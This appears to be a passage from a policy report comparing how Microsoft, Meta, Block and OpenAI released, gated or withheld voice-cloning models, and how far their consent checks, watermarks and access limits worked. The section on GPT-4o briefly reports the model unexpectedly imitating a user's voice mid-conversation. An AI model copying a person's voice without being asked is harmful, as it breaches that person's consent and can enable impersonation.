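They therefore ran a harder test by passing the real recordings through the same vocoder. When Voicebox had generated 90% of the speech in a clip, the classifier was right 90.7% of the time. Given 1,000 generated clips and 1,000 real ones, it would catch 942 of the fakes and wrongly flag about 127 real recordings. Its accuracy fell to 80.9% when half of the speech was generated and to 70.4% when 30% was. Le and colleagues blame the fall on averaging scores across a clip, since most of the clip is then real. The lower accuracy is still a problem for anyone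 trying to catch a fraudster who changes a few words in a genuine recording.

Someone who rebuilt Voicebox could also attach a different vocoder, and the tests don't show whether the classifier would still work. Outsiders could not easily test this because they could not generate Voicebox speech themselves. The classifier was more than Microsoft's teams had provided, but it was poor protection against copies of the model.

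### Audiobox

Meta loosened its approach within six months. Meta's *Audiobox* (2023) describes a successor to Voicebox, announced on 30 November, that could also generate sound effects and change the style of a voice from a written description, such as "speaks sadly and slowly". Meta offered the model under a research-only licence to a "hand-selected group" of researchers and institutions with experience in speech, and invited applications from people who wanted to study its safety.

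Meta released an interactive public demo in December. To add a voice, users had to read aloud a rapidly changing prompt, a stricter check than the file upload Microsoft accepts for Personal Voice. Meta also watermarked all audio from the model and the demo, and said software could detect the watermark even in very short stretches of sound. Because of state laws, residents of some US states could not use the demo.

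By February 2026 Meta had closed the Audiobox demo. The notice on the demo site gives no reason and directs visitors to Meta's other research. The paper is still public, so people can learn how to build the system even though they can no longer try it under Meta's safeguards.

### Copies built from the papers

The clearest evidence that outsiders could rebuild VALL-E comes from Meta, where Le and colleagues wrote their own version for a speed test less than six months after Microsoft's paper appeared. Their version took 6.2 seconds to do what Microsoft's did in 10, and Microsoft's researchers confirmed the comparison. Microsoft's description was therefore detailed enough for another large laboratory to work from, but the speed test doesn't show that the copy sounded as good. Le and colleagues left VALL-E out of their listening tests because the model was "not available".

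Other research teams quickly extended VALL-E's method, though their systems are not replicas of it. Chen and colleagues cite ELLA-V and RALL-E, which made the output more reliable, and BASE TTS, a billion-parameter model trained on 100,000 hours of speech. *VALL-E R* (2024), a paper on another model in Microsoft's series, adds VALL-T and CLaM-TTS to the list.

The hardware, data and software needed to train such a model were also easy to get, and a university or start-up could afford them. Microsoft trained both VALL-E models on 16 graphics processors of a type already several years old, using public recordings and a free codec. Chen and colleagues found that 10,000 hours of speech gave nearly the same results on LibriSpeech as 50,000.

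Withholding the weights kept the best version away from people who can run a program but can't train a model or wouldn't bother to, probably including telephone fraudsters. That protection lasts only until somebody else publishes comparable weights or sells a similar service. In early 2023, when VALL-E was well ahead of YourTTS, the delay could have protected some people. By the time VALL-E 2 appeared in June 2024, customers could already buy voice cloning from several companies, so withholding one more model probably protected fewer.

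Withholding models also hindered research. Wang and colleagues could not measure how well AudioLM, a speech model from Google, preserved voices because Google had not released it. Meta's researchers then had the same difficulty with VALL-E. People who build detectors of synthetic speech need large amounts of it for training, and a page of selected samples provides little. If the purpose of a delay is to prepare defences, as Ovadya and Whittlestone argued, withholding a model from everyone partly defeats that purpose. Meta's research licence for Audiobox addressed this problem better than withholding Voicebox completely.

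### Publicity or restraint

In July 2024 many news outlets reported that Microsoft considered VALL-E 2 "too dangerous" to release. The OECD's *Microsoft's VALL-E 2 AI Voice Cloning Raises Security Concerns* lists 18 articles about the model, and eight of the headlines use that phrase or its Spanish equivalent. Microsoft does not use the phrase in its paper or on its project page. It describes the risks there and says it has no plans to release the model, but does not give the risks as the reason.

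Journalists supplied the most dramatic claim themselves, which weakens the theory that Microsoft invented a dangerous model to attract attention. The company did put "Human Parity" in the paper's title, which was bound to interest journalists, and it benefited from the coverage.

A better sceptical explanation is that Microsoft never intended to release VALL-E 2. The project page for VALL-E R, also headed *VALL-E Family*, has almost the same ethics statement and the same sentence about having no plans for a product. VALL-E R was mainly meant to make the system faster and more reliable, and Microsoft didn't claim human parity for it, so the statement does not seem to be a response to anything alarming about VALL-E 2. Both pages also include instructions for reporting abuse of a model that the public can't use, which suggests a standard text.

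Standard wording can still reflect a real policy. Microsoft may have decided not to release any voice-cloning model from this group without consent checks and a detector for synthetic speech. If so, the policy did not cover the whole company, because Microsoft later released VibeVoice openly. Without a record of an earlier plan to release VALL-E 2 or of an internal decision about it, there is little evidence that the AI Principles changed what happened to the model.

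The evidence of restraint is stronger for Voicebox, because Meta stated its reason for withholding the model and the decision departed from its recent practice. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Meta had released its LLaMA language models to researchers in February 2023 and that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had committed the company to open-source AI. According to an article carried by cur.at, Meta had also recently open-sourced another multilingual speech model. It did not give researchers even the limited access to Voicebox that they had to LLaMA.

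Publicity is a poor explanation for Meta's decision to withhold Voicebox. Meta's second announcement, written for a general audience and also called *Introducing Voicebox* (2023), describes the model as a breakthrough and mentions neither misuse nor the decision to withhold it. If Meta had wanted to advertise the model's dangers, it would hardly have left them out of the version most people would read.

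It is still hard to attribute Meta's decision to withhold Voicebox to a published principle. Meta said it was balancing openness with responsibility, but that reasoning could justify almost any decision, including the release of LLaMA a few months earlier. Meta also had good reason to avoid blame for a wave of fraudulent calls. Voicebox was not earning money, so withholding it lost the company some goodwill among researchers but no sales. Meta probably did withhold the model out of concern about misuse, but nothing it had published beforehand required it to.

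### Dessa, a research preview in 2026

Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, took a similar approach in October 2026. Block's *Dessa* presents a model that talks and listens at the same time, laughs in the middle of sentences and can sound close to tears. Block trained the model only on recorded conversation, with no text, and says it can run on a high-end MacBook. Visitors to the page can hear recordings of people talking to the model but cannot talk to it themselves. Block is offering early access to "a small group of AI safety researchers" so they can look for risks Block has missed.

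Dessa raises a different worry from VALL-E 2 and Voicebox, which is that listeners will believe they are talking to a human. Block says the model selects its own voice, and the company does not advertise any ability to copy a particular person. According to *Block推出全双工AI语音模型Dessa* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Block wants the researchers to concentrate on the danger of listeners mistaking the model for a human. A consent recording would not help much, since there may be no identifiable speaker to ask.

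Several of the people behind Dessa have withheld a model before, at a Toronto start-up of the same name that built an imitation of the podcaster Joe Rogan's voice in 2019. Croucher (2026), in *The robotic voice was a safety feature. Now it's gone*, recalls that the start-up kept the model private and warned that such technology could be used to impersonate a politician and sway an election. The caution may therefore come more from the researchers than from any company policy, and Block's page does not cite a published principle.

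A small preview would also make sense if Dessa isn't ready, and the hand-picked recordings don't show how often it makes mistakes. This type of system is already available elsewhere. Standard Intelligence, a small laboratory, has open-sourced hertz-dev, an 8.5-billion-parameter model that, like Dessa, works only with audio and can listen while it speaks. Hertz-dev is a base model, meaning it has had no further training for a particular use, so it may be much less convincing than Dessa in conversation.

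Block has a commercial reason to go beyond researcher access. IT之家 reports that Square already uses voice AI to take orders, and a model that runs on local hardware could make such services cheaper. Block calls the researchers' access "early", which implies that others will get access later. Its decision will be more revealing if the researchers find that people often mistake Dessa for a human and Square wants to use it anyway.

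## Microsoft's VibeVoice: open release, misuse and partial withdrawal

Microsoft did not release VALL-E 2, but on 25 August 2025 it made VibeVoice, a model that can clone up to four voices in one recording, available for anyone to download. Eleven days later the company reported that people had misused the model and took down the code, citing responsible AI. Others had already copied the files by then, and Microsoft still offers some of the files.

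### What the model could do

Most voice-cloning models produce a few sentences at a time. *VibeVoice Technical Report* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes one that can produce a 90-minute podcast. The user supplies a script and a voice sample for each speaker, and the model generates the whole conversation, including the transitions between speakers.

The acoustic tokenizer acts as a speaker encoder. Its encoder turns a reference sample into a series of vectors. A language model takes these vectors and the script as input and guides the generation of new vectors, which the tokenizer's decoder turns into sound. The tokenizer uses only 7.5 vectors per second of sound, so a 90-minute (5,400-second) conversation takes 40,500 vectors, which fits within the 65,536 items the language model can handle at once. At VALL-E's 75 frames per second, the same conversation would take 405,000 frames.

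Microsoft released two versions, named 1.5B and 7B after the billions of parameters in their language models. Twenty-four listeners rated eight podcasts for realism, expressiveness and enjoyment. The 7B averaged 3.76 out of 5, compared with 3.66 for a preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro speech model and 3.40 for a test version of ElevenLabs v3. The 7B also mimicked voices much better than the 1.5B. In *VibeVoice*, the conference version of the report, Peng, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran speaker verification software on a larger set of podcasts and measured a similarity of 0.75 for the 7B and about 0.6 for the 1.5B.

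VibeVoice was a bigger advance in length, with podcasts of up to 90 minutes, than in likeness to a real speaker's voice. In the technical report's own comparison, the 7B model scored 0.692 for similarity, and CSM, which the start-up Sesame had already published, scored 0.685. VibeVoice made it easier to fake a long interview or a panel discussion, but someone faking a short message, such as a telephone fraudster, had other free tools.

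### Eleven days in public

The dates come from the front page of Microsoft's code repository, *VibeVoice* (2025), and from a log kept by vibevoice-community (2025), a group of users who maintain their own copy of the project.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 August 2025 | Microsoft releases VibeVoice |
| 26 August | Microsoft publishes the 7B weights |
| 4 September | Users make a backup after Microsoft removes the repository and models |
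| 5 September | Microsoft restores the repository without the code and posts a notice |
| 3 December | Microsoft releases VibeVoice-Realtime, which cannot clone a voice from a recording |

In the notice, Microsoft wrote that it had found people using the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent". It did not describe these uses, count them or say whether anyone had been harmed. It said it acted because "responsible use of AI is one of Microsoft's guiding principles". Microsoft never linked its principles so directly to its decision about VALL-E 2.

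However, the principle was already in force on 25 August, and the misuse was easy to foresee. The technical report warns that people could use the model for impersonation, fraud and disinformation. Microsoft's model card, the document that accompanies the weights, forbids cloning a real person's voice without "explicit, recorded consent". Its examples of forbidden cloning include satire, advertising, ransom demands and getting past voice checks. After the release, Microsoft learned that some people would ignore the card, but it probably learned little about what the model could do.

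Microsoft might have learned the same lesson with less harm if it had released the models more slowly. It released the 7B model one day after the 1.5B, whereas OpenAI left about three months between successive sizes of GPT-2. Since the misuse came to light within eleven days, even a two-week gap would have given Microsoft a chance to see it before publishing the version that copies voices best.

### Two versions of the notice

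Microsoft later rewrote the notice. The original survives in *VibeVoice*, a December 2025 copy of the repository kept by the GitHub user ivanrdg. In the original notice, Microsoft said it had disabled the repository "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". By May 2026, Microsoft said only that it had "removed the VibeVoice-TTS code from this repository". Both versions are dated 5 September 2025, so a reader of the second has no sign that the first existed.

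Microsoft's original statement said the repository would stay closed until "out-of-scope use" was no longer possible. Microsoft could never meet that condition, because it could not stop people from misusing files they had already downloaded. It presumably had impersonation in mind, but taken literally, the condition also covered background music and all languages except English and Chinese, which the model card for the 1.5B model lists as out of scope.

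The change may simply have been a correction. Microsoft started using the repository again in December to distribute VibeVoice-Realtime, so for a while the same page announced a new model and described the repository as disabled. But the edit also removed the only public commitment about what had to happen before the code came back, and Microsoft did not replace it with a more realistic one, such as a promise to add consent checks first. The project's separate website, also called *VibeVoice* (2025), still had the original wording in May 2026.

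### What stayed online

The new wording is more accurate in one respect, because it mentions only the code, and Microsoft went on distributing the smaller model. In August 2026, Microsoft's *VibeVoice-1.5B* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, still offered the complete weights in files from the original upload. According to vibevoice-community, Microsoft took down "models" as well as code in September 2025. If the 1.5B was among them, Microsoft later put it back unchanged.

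Microsoft did not restore the 7B. Its model card marks the model "Disabled", and in July 2026 its *VibeVoice* collection on Hugging Face listed the 1.5B, the Realtime model and a speech recogniser, but not the 7B. Microsoft may have withheld the 7B because it mimics voices better than the 1.5B, although the company has not said so. It may also have had a commercial motive, since the 7B was free, outscored ElevenLabs and competed with the voice-cloning service Microsoft sells on Azure. But a company protecting its sales would probably have stopped giving away the 1.5B, which also clones voices.

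Microsoft's treatment of the 1.5B model is harder to explain. Its repository links to the weights but marks the option to try the model online as "Disabled" in the same row of the table. Microsoft therefore disabled online use, which it could monitor, while leaving the weights available to download and use without its oversight.

The research paper does not reflect the withdrawal either. Peng and colleagues presented VibeVoice at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2026. They still say in the published abstract that the code and model are available from Microsoft's repository, and their conference poster has the heading "Code & Checkpoints". Their chart shows the repository's stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, rising to about 40,000 after Microsoft removed the TTS code. Some of that interest will have been in the newer models.

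Users had meanwhile restored everything Microsoft took down. Microsoft had published VibeVoice under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute it if they keep the copyright notice. The community project therefore needed no permission to republish the code, and it links to both sizes of the model. In August 2026 the Hugging Face account vibevoice was offering the 7B model in a format that works with a widely used software library. The maintainers of the copy at vibevoice-community have also added software for training VibeVoice further, so users can adapt it to a new language or a particular voice.

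So anyone who wanted the withdrawn model could get it from a maintained source with instructions. Removing it probably deterred people who looked only at Microsoft's page, and it let the company stop distributing a model it no longer thought safe to release, but there is no evidence that the removal reduced misuse.

Withholding the weights from the start would have achieved more, because VibeVoice is harder to rebuild than VALL-E. According to Peng and colleagues, training the 1.5B model alone took about 170 hours on 64 graphics processors, four times as many as Microsoft used for VALL-E, and the training data came from an internal collection of podcasts instead of public recordings. Most people who downloaded VibeVoice could not have rebuilt it themselves, though a well-funded laboratory could.

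### Safeguards on somebody else's computer

Microsoft released VibeVoice with safeguards. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Unveils VibeVoice for Longer Conversational AI Audio* mentions a spoken disclaimer, a hidden watermark and a ban on impersonation. Jinstudio's *VibeVoice*, a copy of Microsoft's model card for the 1.5B model, describes these in more detail and adds that Microsoft logged requests to the model. Jinstudio's *VibeVoice Realtime 0.5B*, a copy of the card for the December model, lists slightly different safeguards.

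| Safeguard | 1.5B card | Realtime card | What it depends on once someone has the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken disclaimer, such as "This segment was generated by AI" | Yes | Yes | The user leaving it in place |
| Audio watermark | Yes | Yes | The user leaving it in place, and a listener being able to check for it |
| Logging of requests, with quarterly statistics | Yes | Not listed | The user's computer reporting to Microsoft |
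| Ban on impersonation without recorded consent | Yes | Yes | The user obeying it, or Microsoft finding and suing the user |
| Ban on interfering with safeguards | Not listed | Yes | The same |
| No encoder for new voices | No | Yes | The user being unable to get or build a replacement |

Logging is the weakest of these measures for a downloaded model, because someone running VibeVoice on a private computer sends Microsoft nothing to record. Microsoft may have written the line about logging with its online demo in mind. The company did find misuse, perhaps from clips posted publicly, but it has not said whether logs helped.

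The disclaimer and watermark can work on a private computer only if the user cooperates. They are useful for honest users, who may want listeners to know that a podcast is synthetic, and for careless ones who never change the default settings. A determined fraudster has good reason to avoid them. Even an intact watermark has limited use, because outsiders must ask Microsoft to verify a recording, as with Personal Voice. The cards direct them to the research team's contact address.

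The ban on impersonation is also legally uncertain. Microsoft says in the model card that the release is "not intended or licensed" for cloning people without recorded consent, but the MIT licence contains no such limit. A court might have to decide which text governs. On Azure, by contrast, Microsoft can enforce its rules by closing a customer's account.

### The Realtime model

Microsoft took a different approach with VibeVoice-Realtime in December. The model has a 0.5-billion-parameter language model, speaks in one voice at a time and starts talking about 300 milliseconds after it receives text. Combined with voice cloning, a tool that fast could suit live telephone fraud, which Microsoft had declared out of scope in August.

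This time Microsoft withheld the encoder, the part that makes cloning possible, "to avoid users creating embedding on their own", according to the model card. Microsoft supplies each voice in "embedded" form: it has already run the recording through the encoder and publishes only the resulting numbers. Users choose among preset voices such as Emma and Carter. The release includes the decoder, which the model needs to produce sound.

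In the December notice that ivanrdg preserved, Microsoft said it made the change to reduce the risk of deepfakes and to make the model start speaking sooner. Preparing voices in advance does save time, but Microsoft could have kept that saving and still published the encoder for people who wanted to prepare their own. The concern about deepfakes therefore better explains why Microsoft withheld the encoder.

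Microsoft released the Realtime model without its ability to clone voices. In a cloning test reported on Microsoft's model card, the model scored 0.695 for similarity to the original speaker, compared with 0.662 for Voicebox and 0.643 for VALL-E 2. By this measure, the small, fast Realtime model copied voices better than VALL-E 2, which Microsoft had withheld in 2024. The restricted model was still popular. In July 2026 Hugging Face listed about 649,000 downloads for Realtime and 35,000 for the older 1.5B model, although Realtime's speed and smaller size probably explain much of the difference.

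Users who want another voice must contact the team. This is gated access, but much less formal than Azure's. Microsoft publishes no application form, list of permitted uses or consent procedure for these requests, and there appears to be no public record of whom it has approved. It has itself added voices in nine more languages, including French and Japanese, and 11 more English voices.

Realtime is the best evidence that the events of September changed Microsoft's behaviour, because the company acted before the release and named the risk it wanted to reduce. But the change covers only the new model. People who want to clone a voice, which Realtime cannot do, can download the 1.5B model from the same Microsoft collection.

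### Why Microsoft did not gate it

When VibeVoice came out, Microsoft had for more than four years required Azure customers to apply for access to voice cloning. It has not explained why VibeVoice needed no such control. The obvious difference is that Azure's voice cloning is a commercial product, while VibeVoice was a Microsoft Research experiment whose model card limits it to research. That limit has little practical effect, because the same files work as well for fraud as for research.

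There is some overlap between the VALL-E and VibeVoice teams, which weakens another possible explanation, that different researchers applied different standards. Furu Wei, the contact person for VibeVoice, is also the last-named author of the 2023 VALL-E paper. Yet while Microsoft's ethics statement for VALL-E 2 called for a consent protocol, the 1.5B model has only a sentence in its model card forbidding cloning without consent.

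The researchers had a reason to publish openly. In the technical report they complain that most earlier systems for long conversations were either closed or unstable, so a free and stable one was part of their contribution. PYMNTS described VibeVoice as a counter to NotebookLM, Google's podcast generator. Azure's approval process would have defeated the purpose of an open release and been hard to enforce on a download. But Microsoft could have released the model with a fixed set of voices, as it did three months later.

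It is not clear what review VibeVoice had. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*, which came out before the model, has a chapter on how the company decides whether to release generative models. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes "a central pre-release oversight process" that checks whether teams have dealt with the risks. The notices, the model cards and the main text of the technical report don't mention such a review of VibeVoice.

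The model card's list of out-of-scope uses looks like a product of Microsoft's Impact Assessment. In its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission, Microsoft explains that it uses this assessment to ask teams to consider "unsupported uses", meaning foreseeable uses that a system was not designed for. If the list came from that exercise, the team identified impersonation as a risk before the release and dealt with it mainly by telling people not to do it. The team could also have copied the list from a template.

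Microsoft's researchers were more open about an earlier mistake. In 2024 they withdrew WizardLM-2, a text model, within hours of publishing it. Teiss' *Microsoft pulls WizardLM-2 AI model due to missed toxicity testing* reports that the developers apologised for skipping a required test and promised to run it before releasing the model again. With VibeVoice, outsiders can't tell whether the team skipped a review or the reviewers approved an open voice-cloning model.

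## OpenAI's Voice Engine: from a ten-developer preview to custom voices

Microsoft published VibeVoice and then restricted it, whereas OpenAI gradually widened access to Voice Engine, a voice-cloning model it built in late 2022. OpenAI first offered speech in a few preset voices, then let a handful of partners clone voices, and in December 2025 began offering cloning to a wider group of approved customers. Reporters also learned of a launch plan that OpenAI later cut back, so what it released can be compared with what it had planned, which is not possible for Custom Neural Voice or VALL-E 2.

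### The same model behind preset and cloned voices

Voice Engine is a zero-shot system that reads a text aloud in someone's voice, using a 15-second sample of their speech. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) explains that the model learned to predict the sounds a given speaker would probably make by training on recordings paired with transcripts. To generate speech, it starts with random noise and removes the noise in steps until the result resembles how the person in the sample would read the text.

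OpenAI made its preset voices the same way. For the speech API it opened in November 2023, it had professional actors record a 15-second sample for each of the six voices. Willison (2024) had already built a tool on that API, but was still surprised by this detail in *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research*, a blog post about OpenAI's explanation. Developers had been using a cloning system for months but couldn't give it their own recordings. OpenAI ran the model on its own servers, so it could prevent custom cloning by refusing outside samples, whereas Microsoft removed a component from VibeVoice-Realtime.

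| Date | Step | Who could choose the voice to be copied |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | OpenAI builds Voice Engine and tests it internally | OpenAI |
| Summer 2023 | OpenAI demonstrates the model to policymakers | OpenAI |
| September 2023 | ChatGPT starts speaking in preset voices | OpenAI |
| November 2023 | API customers get six preset voices | OpenAI |
| Late 2023 | Private tests of cloning begin | A few partners |
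| 29 March 2024 | OpenAI announces the model but opens no sign-ups | About 10 developers |
| 15 December 2025 | OpenAI adds custom voices to its API | "Eligible" customers |
| 16 October 2026 | OpenAI adds voices made from a text description | Nobody, since these voices need no recording |

This looks like a staged release, but OpenAI never published a test that the model had to pass before the next stage. In its March announcement, *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), OpenAI promised only to make a better-informed decision about "whether and how to deploy this technology at scale". It had been similarly vague about GPT-2.

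OpenAI can still reverse any of these steps. It will shut off three older text-to-speech models on 6 January 2027 as part of routine upgrades, according to an email quoted in *OpenAI silences familiar voices* (Snell, 2026). That control hurts honest users. Snell mentions Listen Later, an app that reads saved articles aloud. Its users, many of them visually impaired, will lose voices they have listened to for years.

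### A launch for 100 developers becomes a preview for 10

In early March 2024 OpenAI was preparing a larger release. It told reporters at a briefing that as many as 100 developers would get the tool through an application process, The Japan Times (2024) reported. OpenAI intended to launch it on 7 March under the name "Custom Voices", according to BGR's *ChatGPT delayed a feature that people shouldn’t be allowed to use anyway* (2025), which drew on TechCrunch's reporting. OpenAI had set prices and planned to choose developers whose apps provided a "social benefit" or showed "innovative and responsible" uses of the technology.

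OpenAI did not launch Voice Engine on 7 March. When it announced the model on 29 March, a spokesperson said about 10 developers had access and the company had decided against the wider rollout.

OpenAI described five of the early partners, mostly in education and health. Age of Learning used the model for children's lessons, and Dimagi used it to train community health workers in Swahili and Sheng, a mixed language popular in Kenya. Livox gave nonspeaking people a voice that stayed consistent across several languages. Doctors at the Norman Prince Neurosciences Institute, in Rhode Island, restored the voice of a young patient who had lost fluent speech to a brain tumour, using a sample from a video she had recorded for a school project. Only HeyGen, which translates marketing and sales videos while keeping the speaker's voice, had a plainly commercial use.

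The partners had to obtain explicit, informed consent from each speaker and tell listeners that the voices were synthetic. They could not build tools that let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI also watermarked the audio and monitored how partners used the model.

### Why OpenAI changed the plan

The spokesperson attributed the change to feedback from policymakers, industry experts, educators and creatives. *OpenAI Can Re-Create Human Voices—but Won’t Release the Tech Yet* (Edwards, 2024) also reported that OpenAI had scaled back after thinking more about the ethical implications. The announcement instead emphasized that the limited preview was in line with "our approach to AI safety and our voluntary commitments", and called the risks "especially top of mind in an election year".

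The voluntary commitments don't explain the change well. OpenAI didn't specify which ones it meant. It was one of seven AI companies that made pledges to the White House in July 2023, and in February 2024 it signed an accord with other technology companies on deceptive election content. Both were in place when OpenAI was planning to admit 100 developers, so neither alone explains why the number fell to 10 within weeks. The White House pledges called for testing before release and for ways to identify synthetic audio, but they did not limit who could use a voice model.

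OpenAI's general approach is a form of staged release that it calls "iterative deployment". This approach has the same weakness when used as an explanation, because a launch for 100 developers would have fitted it as well as a preview for 10.

The election probably mattered, but OpenAI knew about it when it set the March date. It also knew about the robocalls imitating President Biden, which New Hampshire authorities were still investigating when Fortune's *OpenAI holds back public release of tech that can clone someone’s voice* (2024) covered the announcement. Axios' *OpenAI reveals artificial intelligence tool to re-create human voices* (2024) adds that the Federal Communications Commission had declared AI-generated voices in scam robocalls illegal. That ruling restricted callers but did not require developers to withhold their models. If OpenAI had only wanted to avoid a scandal before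 the vote, it could have launched soon afterwards. In May 2025, six months after the election, BGR found that only a short list of partners had access.

Of the proposed causes, only feedback could have arrived between the plan and the change, so the timing supports the spokesperson's account best. The account still depends on OpenAI's word, because the company did not say who gave the feedback or publish it. OpenAI had also been showing the technology to policymakers since the previous summer, though they may have reacted more strongly to a dated plan for 100 developers than to a demonstration.

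A product that wasn't ready could also explain the delay. OpenAI had priced the service, and it applied to trademark the name Voice Engine on 19 March, 12 days after the missed launch, so it probably still planned to sell it. But it also said that any broad deployment should include a check that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice to the service, and a no-go voice list to block voices "too similar to prominent figures". It didn't claim to have built either safeguard. The model may have been ready before the safeguards were, in which case waiting out of caution meant waiting for the product to be finished.

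OpenAI lost potential sales by adding custom voices to its API about 21 months after the planned launch, since start-ups were already selling voice cloning at the start of that period. It could still earn money from the same technology through its preset voices, which limited the loss. By August 2025 it was competing with ElevenLabs and others for business customers in what VentureBeat called an "increasingly competitive" market. OpenAI therefore held back for longer in the face of competition than it would have if the delay had been purely tactical, though competition may also help to explain why it released custom voices a few months later.

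The change of plan is good evidence that concern about misuse affected the release. It is weaker evidence that a published principle did, because OpenAI had not previously published anything that called for 10 developers instead of 100 or made speaker verification a condition of release. It stated that condition only when it announced the smaller preview.

### GPT-4o's restriction to preset voices

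OpenAI faced a harder version of the problem with GPT-4o, which it demonstrated in May 2024. Voice Engine turns text into speech using a voice sample that somebody deliberately supplies. GPT-4o takes in and produces audio within one model, so a user's voice can become the reference sample whenever they speak to it.

DailyAI's *GPT-4o system card highlights weird voice assistant risks* describes a test conversation in which the model shouted "No!" and then continued in an imitation of the user's voice. Nobody had asked it to, and background noise in the user's audio seems to have caused it. OpenAI reported "rare instances" of such imitation. Futurism called the recording "a wild breach of consent".

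OpenAI had announced in June 2024 that it would restrict GPT-4o's speech to preset voices recorded by professional actors, and described this as consistent with its caution over Voice Engine. The restriction worked differently because OpenAI could refuse a sample for Voice Engine, but with GPT-4o it had to accept the user's audio and stop the model from copying it. It tried to do this by instructing the model to use only the preset voices, and said it was also developing new classifiers, software that sorts outputs into acceptable and unacceptable ones.

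This is firmer evidence for a lasting policy than the Voice Engine preview alone, since OpenAI applied the same limit to a second model and announced it before the general release. The limit had little effect on ordinary use, because people rarely need ChatGPT to answer in their own voice. OpenAI also had a commercial reason for the limit, since a product that unexpectedly mimicked its users would have been hard to sell.

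OpenAI kept the limit in ChatGPT's later voice models. GPT-Live has nine preset voices, and OpenAI promises safeguards against imitating real people (*Introducing GPT‑Live*, 2026). The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) lists voice cloning among the areas that testers found "policy-compliant by default", apparently meaning that the model behaved acceptably without extra training on that point, but gives no figures for it. Two months later OpenAI put GPT-Live-1 into its API, where approved customers can give it a cloned voice, so the ban on cloning applies to ChatGPT and not to the model itself.

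### The dispute over "Sky"

Even OpenAI's preset voices led to a dispute. In May 2024 the actress Scarlett Johansson said that Sky, one of ChatGPT's preset voices, sounded so much like her that close friends could not tell the difference. She had earlier turned down an offer from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to voice ChatGPT. OpenAI suspended Sky and said the voice belonged to a different professional actress using her natural speaking voice.

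Consent rules for cloning don't settle a dispute like this one, because they only require the agreement of the person in the recording. If OpenAI's account is right, the actress behind Sky had agreed, and her voice would have passed both a consent recording and a speaker match. Johansson, who had recorded nothing, objected to the likeness. A no-go list based on similarity might have blocked Sky, but that would also have prevented an actress from selling her own voice because somebody more famous sounds like her.

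### Custom voices for eligible customers

OpenAI's *Changelog* records support for custom voices "for eligible customers" on 15 December 2025. A week later, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced "broader access", which implies that some customers already had the feature. The post does not use the name Voice Engine, and the voices run on newer models, but the feature offers the same ability as Voice Engine under the name OpenAI had planned to use in March 2024.

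OpenAI's way of choosing customers had changed in the meantime. The 2024 plan would have judged developers by what they wanted to build, with social benefit as one of the criteria. In the later post, Salama presents custom voices as a way for organisations to reach customers "in their unique brand voice", and tells interested companies to contact their account director or the sales team. Salama writes that access is limited to eligible customers "to ensure safe use", but doesn't explain what makes a customer eligible. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) still referred customers to the sales team for details of eligibility and the request process.

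A reply on OpenAI's developer forum lists an enterprise-level partnership as one requirement for access, though it is unclear whether the writer was speaking for the company. If the reply is accurate, the requirement resembles Microsoft's rule that only managed customers may clone voices, and it has the same flaw: it selects customers by their commercial ties instead of by how carefully they handle consent. OpenAI hasn't published how many customers it has approved, so the service may have fewer users than the 100 planned for in 2024, or many times more.

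### The 2024 conditions and the 2026 documentation

OpenAI's guide to custom voices, as it stood in late October 2026, lets readers compare the finished product with what the company had said a broad release would need.

| OpenAI's position in March 2024 | Voices made from recordings, October 2026 |
|---|---|
| A broad release should verify that the speaker is knowingly taking part | The speaker reads a set phrase, and the voice must match the sample |
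| A broad release should include a no-go voice list | The guide mentions no such list |
| Partners may not let individual users create their own voices | The guide states no such ban, but each organisation can create at most 20 voices |
| Only trusted partners have access | Only eligible customers have access, through the sales team |

To clone a voice, a customer uploads two recordings. In the first, the speaker reads an approved phrase in one of 16 supported languages. In the English version, the speaker claims to own the voice and adds, "I consent to OpenAI using this voice to create a synthetic voice model." The recording fails if the speaker departs from the script. The second recording is the reference sample, and OpenAI rejects it if the voice does not match the first recording. Like Microsoft, OpenAI does not give the threshold or error rates for that comparison in its guide.

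This meets the first of the 2024 conditions in substance, since a person who reads the phrase will almost certainly know what it is for. The phrase names only OpenAI, so it is less informative than Microsoft's, which names the company that will use the voice. An actor who reads it agrees to the making of a model but does not specify who may use it, for how long or to say what. The customer presumably settles those points in a separate contract that OpenAI may never see. The guide does not explain how a speaker could later withdraw consent.

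The fixed wording also makes the recording easy to reuse. OpenAI sensibly lets a customer use one consent recording for several attempts at the same actor's voice. But nothing in the phrase ties it to a particular customer or date, so a recording made for one company would sound just as valid if another uploaded it. A fraudster could also fake the recording with a rival's cloning service, as with Microsoft's statement. Meta's Audiobox demo and Alania-2 made both reuse and faking harder by using unpredictable prompts. OpenAI relies more on having approved the customer.

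The young patient in OpenAI's 2024 announcement would have difficulty with this procedure. Her doctors could use an old video from school because the preview's terms required consent but not a recording of a set phrase. A patient who can no longer speak fluently may be unable to read the sentence exactly, or may no longer sound like the old recording. The guide gives no alternative for these patients, though the sales team may make exceptions.

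The limit of 20 voices has some of the same effect as the 2024 ban on tools for individual users. A company can clone its spokesperson and several actors, but it can't run an app in which thousands of people clone themselves. OpenAI has relaxed its limit on sample length, from 30 seconds in *Text to speech*, an earlier guide still in use in August 2026, to 60 seconds in the October guide. This probably improves quality more than it increases risk, because Voice Engine already needed only 15 seconds and the October guide allows as little as five seconds of actual speech for GPT-Live.

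### The missing no-go list

OpenAI may keep a no-go list without documenting it, which would make some sense because a published list would show fraudsters which voices were unprotected. But in its 2024 statement, the company said a broad release should be accompanied by such a list, and neither the October guide nor Salama's announcement mentions one. OpenAI could answer that the release is not broad, because customers still need approval. That is a fair reading of the 2024 statement, but it means the condition will not apply as long as OpenAI requires approval.

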